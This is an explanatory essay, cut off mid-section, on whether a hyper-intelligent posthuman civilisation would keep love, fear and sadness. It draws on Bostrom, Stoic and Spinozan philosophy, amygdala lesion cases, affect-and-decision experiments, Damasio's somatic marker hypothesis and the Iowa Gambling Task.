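# Whether a posthuman, hyper-intelligent civilisation would have any place for love, fear and sadness

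## What would it mean for a civilisation to have no place for emotions?

A posthuman civilisation is a hypothetical society whose members, whether descended from humans or built from scratch, greatly exceed any present human in their basic capacities. Some people expect that minds far more intelligent than ours, and more closely linked to one another, would treat feelings as disturbances and remove them. Others reply that emotions are part of how any agent thinks, chooses and values, so a greater mind might have more of them. They disagree partly about facts and partly about values, but a fair amount of the disagreement also comes from using "emotion", "posthuman" and "no place" to mean different things.

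### The parts of an emotion

The usual example of an emotion is the fear of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear on the path. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), one can pick out several things that happen in that moment:

- appraisal: the hiker takes the bear to be dangerous
- bodily change: heart rate and blood pressure go up
- a shift of attention: the bear crowds out everything else
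- readiness to act: the hiker is about to run
- conscious feeling: the hiker is afraid, and it is unpleasant

There is also a facial expression, with raised eyelids and a dropped jaw. Some of the parts have their own functions. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a comparative science of emotion* that a faster heartbeat brings oxygen to the muscles for running, and that wide eyes may help the hiker see threats at the edge of vision. They describe the parts as only loosely coordinated, and count conscious feeling as one of them.

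Theorists have never agreed on which of these parts an emotion must have. One tradition identifies fear with the feeling, another with the evaluation of the bear as dangerous, and another with the motivation to get away. Scarantino's *Introduction to Volume II* of a guide to emotion theory suggests that a broad working definition can combine all three. Keeping the feeling separate is more useful for thinking about unfamiliar minds. An emotion can then be defined by its function, as a state that involves appraising a situation as good or bad for what one cares about, and that changes attention, motivation and action together. A feeling is the conscious experience of that state. When nobody knows whether there is any experience, the cautious term is "functional emotion", meaning a state that functions as an emotion whether or not it comes with a feeling.

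This separation has some experimental support, much of it from research on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to organise responses to threat. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* describes an experiment in which Inman and colleagues applied electrical stimulation directly to the amygdala. Eight people showed bodily changes typical of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat and sweatier skin, but only one reported feeling afraid. In a later experiment, *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, stimulation improved patients' memory for objects a day later. No patient reported an emotional response during the 80 stimulation trials, and in a separate test they could not reliably tell real stimulation from sham.

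*The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011) describes a patient known as SM, who has damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Researchers exposed her to live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films, but she never reported more than minimal fear. She may still be able to feel fear, because *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* reports that three patients with amygdala damage on both sides all had panic attacks when they inhaled carbon dioxide. One explanation is that the damage stops sights and sounds from causing fear, while signals from inside the body can still cause it by another route. If so, SM's deficit is more in appraising outside dangers than in feeling fear.

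Dissociations also occur in the opposite direction. Paul and colleagues note that some people with psychopathy report fear but show little of it in their bodies or behaviour. They also describe a patient in a vegetative state who, when stimulated, screamed and clenched their teeth in what looked like rage, although doctors considered the patient entirely unconscious.

None of this demonstrates that a person can have a complete emotion without feeling it. Paul and colleagues found no thoroughly documented clinical case that ties such a condition to a particular brain injury, and some earlier experiments with amygdala stimulation did produce feelings of fear. Images that people do not consciously see can alter their behaviour and bodily state, but the people may still feel slightly uneasy. Few studies check for this, which weakens them as evidence of unfelt emotion. The evidence shows that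 parts of human emotions can separate for a while. It does not show that a mind could have every other part of fear for a lifetime without feeling anything.

### Fear, sadness and love

Fear responds to danger, and usually makes a creature watchful and gets it out of the way. Sadness responds to loss, or to being blocked from an important goal and able to do little about it. It slows people down and turns them inward. Scarantino lists letting go of unattainable goals and drawing help from others among its functions.

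Love responds to someone as desirable or dear, and usually moves the lover to be with that person and to benefit them. Scarantino's summary is mainly about romantic love, but the wish to be close and to do good also fits love between parents and children or between friends. Love differs from fear and sadness in its object. Fear of a bear is fear of what the bear might do, and any equally dangerous animal would cause the same fear. But if someone loves Mary, perhaps no statement about her, however long, captures what they love about her.

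### Who the posthumans are

The word "posthuman" does not imply coldness, although popular images of advanced minds tend to be cold. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan, which is the capacity to stay healthy and active; cognition; and emotion, which is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with fitting feelings to events and other people.

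The posthuman Bostrom imagines has just turned 170, takes joy in each day, and is always ready to sympathise with people who suffer misfortune and help them recover. Bostrom admits it is hard to say what a posthuman level of emotional capacity would be, since people disagree about which emotional characters are better. He also suspects there are valuable emotions that human brains cannot produce. He compares us to a child who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

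But the definition requires only one of the three capacities, so a being with an immense intellect and no emotions would also count as posthuman. The definition shows that a posthuman with emotions is a coherent idea, but it gives no reason to expect one.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. A superintelligence would therefore have to be very good at dealing with any emotional creatures it met. Bostrom explicitly left open whether it would be conscious. He also left open what it would be made of, and allowed that it might be a network of computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. A civilisation of closely linked minds could count as a superintelligence if it formed a single mind,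 but not if it were many separate minds that communicated well.

Where the minds come from matters more for predicting their emotions. Some posthumans would inherit their minds from humans. An enhanced human begins with a human brain, and an upload is a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed emulation of a particular brain. An accurate emulation would reproduce whatever functions fear and love had in the original, although philosophers disagree about whether it would feel them. Bostrom describes how a person might become posthuman and remain the same person. Her new capacities add to the old ones, the change is gradual, she freely chooses each step, and she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. Somebody who took that route would keep most of her attachments and probably some of her fears.

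Unlike an upload, a designed mind would not start with human emotions. Natural selection gave animals fear because frightened animals tended to survive, but a designer may have other ways to keep a machine out of trouble, or may not mind losing it. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect uploads to lose the capacity for love, or designed minds to have it. Many confident statements about "posthumans" in general are about only one of these groups, and a civilisation might contain both.

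### Three meanings of "no place"

Someone who predicts that a civilisation will have no place for emotions may mean that nothing in it performs the function of an emotion. This "no function" version of the prediction is the most radical and the hardest to test, because the answer depends on how abstractly one describes the function. Scarantino makes a related point about the behaviour that goes with human emotions: a more general description covers more cases but is less informative. If fear is just "detecting and avoiding danger", a smoke alarm wired to a sprinkler comes close to having it, whereas no computer has fear if it requires a pounding heart.

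The definition above falls between these extremes, since it requires an appraisal that changes attention, motivation and action together. Some theories suggest that a mind would need little machinery to meet it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reisenzein holds that emotions come from mechanisms that compare each new belief with the mind's existing beliefs and desires. The comparison produces signals of surprise and of satisfied or frustrated desire, which redirect attention and update the mind's picture of the world. A mind with goals and changing information might well contain similar mechanisms. Anyone who predicts "no function" needs to explain how such a mind would manage without them.

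Another possible meaning is "no feeling", where the functions of emotions are still carried out but nobody feels anything. Such a civilisation could flee from dangers and protect its members, and an outside observer might be unable to distinguish it from one full of feeling. Its members could still be conscious in other ways, since one can at least imagine a being that sees and thinks but finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

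In the mildest version, "no authority", feelings occur but carry no weight in decisions. Humans can already do this a little. Someone who is afraid of flying but knows it is safe can board the plane anyway.

It is less clear that a whole civilisation could deny its feelings any authority without strain. The philosopher Bennett Helm points out that a fear one disagrees with still pushes one to act, unlike an optical illusion. A straight pencil in water only looks bent, while fear of a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon pushes visitors to step back even if they believe it is safe. The civilisation would have to keep resisting that push or weaken it. On theories that identify emotions with motivations, a fear that no longer pushed at all would no longer be fear. "No authority" might then be a stage on the way to one of the other two.

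It also matters whether the claim is about the civilisation's members or its institutions. A court's rulings can be unaffected by pity even if every judge on it feels pity. A civilisation could likewise keep emotion out of its public decisions while its members had rich emotional lives in private.

### A lost settlement

Suppose a civilisation spread over several stars receives a message that a stellar flare destroyed a distant settlement eleven years ago, killing its two million inhabitants. The news involves a loss, and also a danger, because other settlements orbit similar stars. For those who knew any of the dead, it also involves love.

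If the civilisation has no functional emotions, it records two million fewer people, a closed trade route and a higher estimated risk of flares. Other settlements may get better shielding if the new estimate justifies the expense. But the news does not take over anyone's attention or disrupt their other plans, and nobody values any of the dead in a way that they would not value a suitable replacement.

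The scene is different if the civilisation has functional emotions but no feelings. Alarm spreads through the network and ships change course. Minds that had worked with the dead for centuries slow down, abandon their joint projects and seek each other out. A human watching through a telescope would call this mourning, though none of the minds feels any pain.

Where feelings exist but have no authority, the survivors grieve, but the planners give their grief no weight in deciding whether to rebuild. The planners might still care a great deal about the survivors' welfare, and so treat the grief as an injury to be relieved as fast as possible. But they would not take it as a judgement about what had been lost, which might be a reason to leave the site empty or to build a memorial there.

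One can predict any of these outcomes without approving of it. A forecaster could be right that nobody would weep for the lost settlement, but whether somebody should would still be an open question. Bostrom makes a similar distinction between objections to posthumanity. Some are empirical claims that creating posthumans is impossible, would cost too much or would harm society. Others are value claims that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones or that becoming posthuman would be bad for us. The two kinds need different support. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but eliminates every form of being worth caring about. He presents these as dystopias and discusses how to avoid them. Someone else might expect grief to survive among posthumans and wish that it would not.

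## Why might a more intelligent civilisation treat feelings as disturbances?

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that fear, grief and craving are mistakes, and that a perfectly wise person would therefore have none of them. Someone forecasting the posthuman future can take over that thought and add some claims about evolution and technology. The strongest version of the case goes roughly like this:

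1. An emotion involves a judgement about how good or bad something is.
2. In humans these judgements are quick approximations, and they are often wrong.
3. A more intelligent mind could reach the same judgements more accurately by other means, so relying on emotions would cost it more than it gained.
4. The more closely minds are linked, the further one member's emotional mistakes spread.
5. A civilisation that can redesign its minds will remove whatever does more harm than good.

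### Passions as false judgements

The Stoics sorted the passions by whether a thing seems good or bad and whether it is already here or still to come. Cicero, in *Tusculan Disputations*, used the word "perturbations" for them, and reported that the Stoics also allowed the wise person, or sage, three calm emotions:

| What the mind judges | Passion | The sage's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Something good is here | Delight | Joy |
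| Something good is coming | Craving | Wishing |
| Something bad is coming | Fear | Caution |
| Something bad is here | Distress | None |

The gap in the last row follows from the Stoic theory of value. According to Diogenes Laertius, in *Stoic Doctrines (2)*, the Stoics counted only virtue as good and only vice as bad. They called life, health and wealth "indifferent", along with death, disease and poverty. Preferring health to disease was reasonable, but someone who fell ill had not suffered anything truly bad. Sages have no vices, so they have nothing bad in the present to be distressed about. Caution survives because they can still take care not to act badly in future.

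Stoic sages can still feel goodwill and affection, which Diogenes Laertius lists as kinds of wishing. He says the Stoics thought that good people naturally love their children and bad people do not. But he lists passionate love as a craving and pity as a kind of distress. He adds that some bad people are also free of passions, but only because they are hard and nothing makes an impression on them. By that standard, deleting its emotions would not be enough to make a civilisation wise.

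The Stoic argument that grief is a mistake works only if no loss is really bad, and it is hard to see why greater intelligence would lead anyone to that conclusion. A superintelligence might conclude that the deaths of two million people were very bad. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees with the Stoics that emotions are judgements, but thinks many of the judgements in grief are true.

Spinoza's argument does not depend on Stoic values. For him, an emotion is a passion when its causes lie partly outside the mind and the mind understands them only confusedly. In Part V of *The Ethics* (1677), he claimed that such an emotion stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear idea of it. Suppose a woman hates a colleague who insulted her. If she comes to see the insult as the product of his exhaustion, her own pride and many earlier events, her hatred weakens. Spinoza thought grief eases in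 a similar way once people see that they could not have kept what they lost. He pointed out that nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk, because everyone regards that as natural and necessary.

In Part 3 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argued that some emotions are active, meaning that they come from the mind's own understanding. All of these are forms of pleasure or desire, and one is the desire to help other people and befriend them. Sadness has no active form, and neither does fear, which he defined as a kind of pain about something uncertain. On Spinoza's account, a mind with perfect understanding would therefore still feel something like love, but not sadness or fear.

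Both views face the problem that understanding often fails to change an emotion, as with the visitors who step back from a transparent platform they know to be safe. In Part 4, Spinoza answered that true knowledge cannot restrain an emotion merely by being true, but only by acting as a stronger emotion. If he was right, a civilisation with far better understanding would still have emotions, though different ones from ours.

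### Emotions as approximations

The modern version of the argument doesn't have to claim that emotions are irrational. An animal that hears a rustle in the grass has no time to work out what made it. Fear supplies a quick but biased answer, because running from nothing does much less harm than staying when there is a predator. If being caught is a thousand times worse than a wasted sprint, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. Nearly all of its alarms may then be false, even though its fear is triggered at the right threshold.

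A mind with better senses and more computing power could tell one rustle from another, and would need fewer false alarms. Some simple statistics show how the value of a rough emotional estimate falls as other estimates improve. Suppose a mind has an emotional estimate of some danger and a reasoned one. Both are right on average, their errors are independent, and the typical sizes of the errors are *e* for the emotion and *r* for the reasoning. The most accurate combination gives the emotion a weight of

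*r*² / (*r*² + *e*²).

If reasoning and emotion are equally rough guides to a judgment, each should get half the weight. If reasoning becomes ten times more accurate and emotion doesn't improve, emotion's share should drop to about 1%. If a mind still gave emotion half the weight, most of its errors would come from emotion. In this sense, emotional errors matter more as a mind gains time and information.

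An emotion should get some weight in a decision as long as it reflects something that the reasoning has missed. That weight could fall to zero if the reasoning already used everything the emotion responds to. A designer might then prefer to leave emotions out and write an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes.

It is also unclear whether greater intelligence would remove these limits, because they are relative to the problem being solved, and a posthuman civilisation would have harder problems. It might have to respond to events many light-years away using information that is years old, or deal with rivals as intelligent as itself, which it may find about as hard to predict as we find one another. It would have no use for a human's fear of snakes, but it might still need some quick and rough way of judging danger.

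### Sadness and the price of a highlighter

Some brain-injured patients gamble better than healthy people in some games, but most of the evidence on how badly emotions distort human judgement comes from healthy people whose feelings are unrelated to the decision they are making. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein showed 199 people, most of them students, one of three film clips: a sad one in which a boy's mentor died, a disgusting one in which a man used a filthy toilet, or a neutral one of fish swimming around a reef. The sad and disgusted groups then wrote about how they would feel in that situation.

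In what looked like a separate study, half the participants owned a set of highlighter pens and made 28 choices between keeping it and taking cash, in amounts from $0.50 to $14. The others chose between getting the set and getting the cash. One choice, picked at random, was carried out. People usually ask more for something they own than they would give up to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The neutral group showed this effect, with an average selling price of $4.80 and an average "choice price" of $3.70.

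In *Heartstrings and Purse Strings* (2004), sadness reversed the pattern, with average prices of $3.06 to sell and $4.57 to acquire. Disgust lowered both prices and eliminated the gap between them. No participant guessed that the experiment was about the films' effect on prices. Lerner and colleagues think sadness makes people want to change their circumstances, whether by getting rid of something or getting something new, while disgust makes them want to expel things and take nothing in.

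Part of this result has held up. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, tested 111 students using different films and a water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average, and the others at $5.35. Combining the two experiments gives an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.12 to 0.77. They did not test disgust or selling prices, and Lerner worked on both studies. There is also some reason to doubt the explanation. In the pilot study for a preregistered replication, *"Heart Strings and Purse Strings" Revisited*, the wish to change one's circumstances correlated more strongly with disgust (0.66) than with sadness (0.45).

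Research on other decisions is patchy:

- Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, found that emotions from an unrelated source did change how people valued lotteries.
- Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, repeated three earlier experiments with 780 people. Emotions predicted how optimistic people were about risks in general, but not which risks they preferred to take.
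- Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, induced disgust in three ways in a total of 1,239 people and found no effect on unethical behaviour.

In a sample of thousands, film clips that clearly changed people's moods also did not change how much risk they took with money. So unrelated emotions sometimes distort decisions, but the distortion is modest and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will appear. The highlighter study does not show that people without strong emotions judge well, either. The neutral group put two different values on the same pens, and the disgusted group did best by the economist's standard of consistency.

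### One victim and many

Compassion is faulty in a different way, because it barely responds to numbers. In a 2004 experiment, Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots stood for the pandas, people offered more for four than for one. When they saw photographs of cute pandas, the number made hardly any difference. Another experiment in the same paper found that the value of music books, which people have feelings about, affected them less than the value of cash. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this second experiment and classes the outcome as mixed. The effect appeared again, but it was small.

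Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported something similar for human victims in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). People who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Those who read both gave $1.43. The greater generosity towards a single victim has not replicated well. In *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman asked about a thousand people for hypothetical donations and found that they gave no more to the single girl. But people did not give more to the millions either, so they were still insensitive to the number of victims.

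The cause of that weakness matters. In 2011 Cameron and Payne had people read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. People felt less compassion for the eight than for the one only if they expected to be asked for money. Cameron and Payne concluded that people suppress their compassion when they expect it to be expensive. If so, the fault lies in how people control the emotion, and removing compassion would make things worse. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) contested that explanation. The main alternative is that feelings cannot grow in proportion to large numbers. A mind with that limitation could still use compassion to recognise that one death is bad, then multiply by the number of deaths.

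### When one member's panic becomes everyone's

The argument from connection does not require emotions to be especially unreliable. Suppose each panicking member of a society passes the panic to 1% of the members it is linked to. If everyone has 50 links, each case causes half a new case on average, and an outbreak reaches about two members before it dies out. If everyone has 200 links, each case causes two more, and a single false alarm could spread through most of the society.

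A shared mood can also do harm without any panic. Large groups often judge well because their members' separate errors cancel out, but a shared mood can push those errors in the same direction, so that they no longer do. If the correlation between any two members' errors is only 0.1, a million members together are about as accurate as ten independent judges.

The largest experiment on emotional contagion is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014). For a week in 2012 they altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and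 slightly more negative ones. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, roughly a twentieth of the effect of sadness on choice prices.

The study counted words rather than asking users how they felt, so they may have been matching their friends' tone without sharing their mood. (It also drew heavy criticism because the users had not specifically agreed to take part.) Even if the contagion was real, it was far too weak for one person's panic to spread to everyone. There is little evidence of emotional herding in markets either. An earlier experiment had suggested that excited traders produce bigger price bubbles, but FORRT's *Bubbling with Excitement* records a high-powered replication that found an effect indistinguishable from zero.

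Minds that shared their states directly might spread feelings far more easily than Facebook posts do, and no current experiment can rule that out. But the same links would also spread false beliefs and faulty software. And when an alarm is true, spreading it quickly can save lives. The danger comes from copying anything without checking it, which a civilisation could address when designing the links.

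### Signals and disturbances

In a heating system, a cold draught is a disturbance because it pushes the room away from the target temperature, and the system would work just as well without it. The thermometer reading is a signal, because the system needs it to correct the temperature. A thermometer that hangs in the sun and reads three degrees too high also pushes the room off target, but a sensible engineer would subtract three degrees or move it into the shade rather than throw it away.

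An emotion counts as a disturbance, then, only if it pushes a mind away from its goals and carries no information the mind can use. Whether it meets both conditions depends on the decision and on what else the mind knows. The highlighter participants' sadness was an appropriate response to a film about a death, but it was irrelevant to the value of pens. After the flare destroys the distant settlement, alarm is useful to people living around similar stars. Once engineers have fully estimated the risk, the alarm may add no information, though it could still get the shielding built sooner.

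Each of the faults above can be corrected without removing the emotion. A mind could track what caused its sadness and exclude it from unrelated decisions. It could feel compassion for one victim and use arithmetic to account for the rest. Linked minds could pass on an alarm together with its source, so that copies of one report were not mistaken for independent reports, and they could weaken the link when an alarm spread faster than anyone could check it. A civilisation able to remove fear from its members could probably make these adjustments too.

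Showing that emotions cause errors is not enough to justify abolishing them, and this is the main gap in the argument for abolition. One would also have to show that emotions are no longer useful in any decision, or that their benefits don't justify the burden of keeping and correcting them. Most of the evidence here concerns emotions that influence unrelated decisions or don't increase with the size of the problem, and it supports regulating emotions rather than abolishing them.

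Grief is the hardest of the three to defend as an aid to making decisions. Fear can warn of danger early, and love can direct effort towards particular people for years, but grief usually comes when the mind already knows about the loss. A posthuman that could drop goals at will and ask for help by sending a message would not need grief to let go of a hopeless goal or to draw help from others. It could still have a reason to grieve if grief is simply the right response to losing someone, but measuring how well it makes decisions would not settle whether that is true.

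## What happens to human thinking when emotion is lost?

If emotions mostly got in the way of good judgement, people who lost some of them should judge better than the rest of us. Some people have lost part of their emotions through tumours, strokes or rare diseases, and at least one woman seems to have been born with much less fear and anxiety than usual. These cases are the best human evidence on whether thinking depends on emotion, though there are few of them and none involves a complete loss of emotion.

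### Elliot

The best-known case is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties, a good husband and father with a job at a business firm, when a tumour the size of a small orange began to press on the frontal lobes of his brain. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was worst in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the front of the brain, near the midline.

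Afterwards Elliot could not get his job done, although he could do each part of it. When he had to sort a client's documents, he might stop to read one of them for the rest of the day, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or by size. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried briefly and divorced again. By the time Damasio met him, he was living in a sibling's care and could not get disability payments, because several professionals had found nothing wrong with his mind.

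Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were intact. He easily passed a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal damage fail. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested his social knowledge. Elliot thought of as many ways to placate a spouse over a broken flower pot as healthy people did, and he paid more attention to the consequences of actions. He also reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

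Damasio was slow to notice that Elliot described the ruin of his own life like an uninvolved spectator. In many hours of conversation, Elliot showed no sadness, impatience or frustration. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that subjects that used to move him strongly no longer caused any reaction, good or bad. Damasio began to suspect that Elliot could not make decisions because no option felt better or worse to him than another, so none stood out.

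The case has other possible explanations. In most of Saver's tests, Elliot had to list options or predict events. He hardly ever had to choose and then live with the result, so the tests could have missed a fault in his reasoning that appears only when a problem keeps changing. Damasio acknowledged that Elliot might also have had trouble holding a plan in mind for long enough. The same injury could also have flattened his emotions and impaired his decisions without one causing the other. And Elliot still had motives, since he collected junk, started businesses and occasionally lost his temper.

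### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is called the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. He set it out in full in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996). Suppose a woman once went into business with a charming man who cheated her. On Damasio's account, what happens when another charming man offers her a partnership is roughly this:

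1. When she discovered the first fraud she felt sick. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
2. The new offer brings back the facts of the old one, and the link brings back the bodily state. Her stomach may really tighten. Alternatively, the brain areas that monitor her body may go into the pattern they would be in if it had, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
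3. This state attaches to the outcome she is imagining and marks it as bad. She may notice a gut feeling, or the state may bias her thinking without her noticing.
4. She rejects the offer quickly or examines it more closely, and has fewer options left to reason about.

A patient with ventromedial damage would remember the fraud clearly, but the memory would not bring back the bodily state. All the options would then look about equally good, and the patient would have to reason through each one.

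That would be a serious handicap, because plans multiply. Someone who faces ten decisions in a row with five options each has almost ten million possible sequences to compare. If gut feelings rule out three of the five options each time, about a thousand sequences are left. (The feelings also have to rule out the right ones, of course.)

An early experiment fitted the hypothesis. Damasio and his colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, as a sign of emotional arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises. But they did not respond to pictures of mutilation or social catastrophe, whereas healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere did. So the patients' bodies could still produce the response, but it was no longer connected to the meaning of what they saw.

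### The Iowa Gambling Task

To see whether this affected decisions, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa invented a card game. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards. For the first ten cards of each deck, the payoffs are as follows:

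| Deck | Winnings | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | –$250 |
| B | $1,000 | One of $1,250 | –$250 |
| C | $500 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At those rates, someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the whole game, which is more than the loan. Someone who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500.

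In the first study, from 1994, the group compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and settled on them by about halfway. The patients kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost the entire loan and had to borrow more. This was the first laboratory test to detect the kind of trouble Elliot had in everyday life.

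The group then recorded skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they sweated normally after they lost money. They still reacted emotionally to losses that had happened, but not to losses that were likely.

*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises the 1997 experiment, in which the researchers also stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. Healthy players typically had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and understood them by around card 80. But the sweating, and some preference for the good decks, began before the hunch. Several patients also worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

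The researchers concluded that emotional signals can guide people to good choices before they know why the choices are good, and that knowing which choice is good does not guarantee that a person will make it. Later work has challenged the first conclusion much more strongly than the second.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they said. The original questions were open-ended ("Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game"), and people often leave out things they are unsure of. So Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one.

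From the first round of questions, after card 20, most students could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. If anything, the students' knowledge was better than their play. Maia and McClelland added that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any hunch had not reached statistical significance.

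They also questioned whether sweating steers players away from the bad decks. In the original game, those decks have larger wins and losses as well as worse average results, and either could make a player nervous. When Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks but still preferred them. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake without indicating which deck to choose.

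The patients may also have failed because they could not drop a habit that had earned them money. The bad decks look better at the start, and deck B pays $100 a card for some time before its $1,250 penalty arrives. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. In simpler games of this kind, patients with similar damage could report that the rules had changed but kept making the same choices.

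Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was about whether an emotional signal assists a decision, whatever the person knows, and had never required players to be ignorant. They argued that a person needs some kind of stop signal to abandon a choice that used to pay, and they think that signal is emotional. They also pointed out that the patients left a bad deck after a loss, but came back to it sooner and more often than healthy players.

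The argument over the somatic marker hypothesis has never been settled, partly because the hypothesis is vague. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, distinguishes at least two versions that make different predictions. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 overview, lists several more criticisms, including that healthy players vary a lot in their strategies, and notes that defenders consider none of them fatal. The claim that emotions guide decisions through signals from the body has attracted the most scepticism. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats it as a weakened revival of a nineteenth-century theory and rejects it.

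Both sides accept that a person can know which deck is bad and keep drawing from it. Maia and McClelland call the reason for this a fascinating question that nobody has fully answered. This gap between knowing and acting is the finding that matters most for posthumans, because more intelligence would not obviously help patients who already had the right answer. They lacked something that normally turns an answer into an action, and the two sides disagree about whether it is an emotion or a more ordinary ability to update habits.

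### A game that rewards indifference

Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to an appointment on icy roads. Other drivers hit a patch of ice, braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered that one should not brake on ice, and drove calmly across.

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) looked for the same advantage in an experiment. Players started with $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. A bet was worth $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time. A player who did so had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

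Fifteen of the players had damage to brain areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region Elliot lost. They bet in 84% of rounds, against 58% for healthy people and 61% for patients with damage elsewhere. The difference was largest just after a loss:

| Group | Bets after a loss | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion areas (15 people) | 85% | $25.70 |
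| Healthy (19) | 41% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere (7) | 37% | $20.07 |

The final amounts exaggerate the patients' advantage. Patients with damage to emotion areas of the brain made about five more bets than the healthy players, and each extra bet was worth 25 cents on average, so the additional bets should have earned them roughly $1.30 more. The actual gap was $2.90, which means more than half of it was probably luck in the coin tosses. The number of bets is the better measure, and the patients clearly did better on it.

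All fifteen had done badly at the Iowa game. The two games differ in how much a player can learn from a loss. In the Iowa game the odds are hidden, and losses are the main clue to which decks are bad, so a player who shrugs them off misses useful information. In the coin game everyone knows the odds, and one toss has no bearing on the next. The sting of a loss, which can put someone off betting again, is therefore informative in the Iowa game but only interferes with decisions in the coin game.

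Shiv and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the brain handles known and unknown odds differently. They also did not test a bet that lost money on average. If the patients would have accepted such a bet just as readily, they did well more because of the game the experimenters chose than because they thought more clearly. This is a real possibility, given the catastrophic losses in the Iowa game.

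### Fear without the amygdala

SM, the woman whom snakes and a haunted house barely frightened, lost both amygdalae in late childhood. According to Medical News Today, the cause was a rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, and she was 44 in 2013. That year, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues reported in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* that she was one of the three patients who panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide.

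The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes how a single breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide made the patients gasp, become distressed and try to rip off their masks. Afterwards they called the feeling panic and said it was completely new to them. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had expected the gas to have little effect, because he had found that in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

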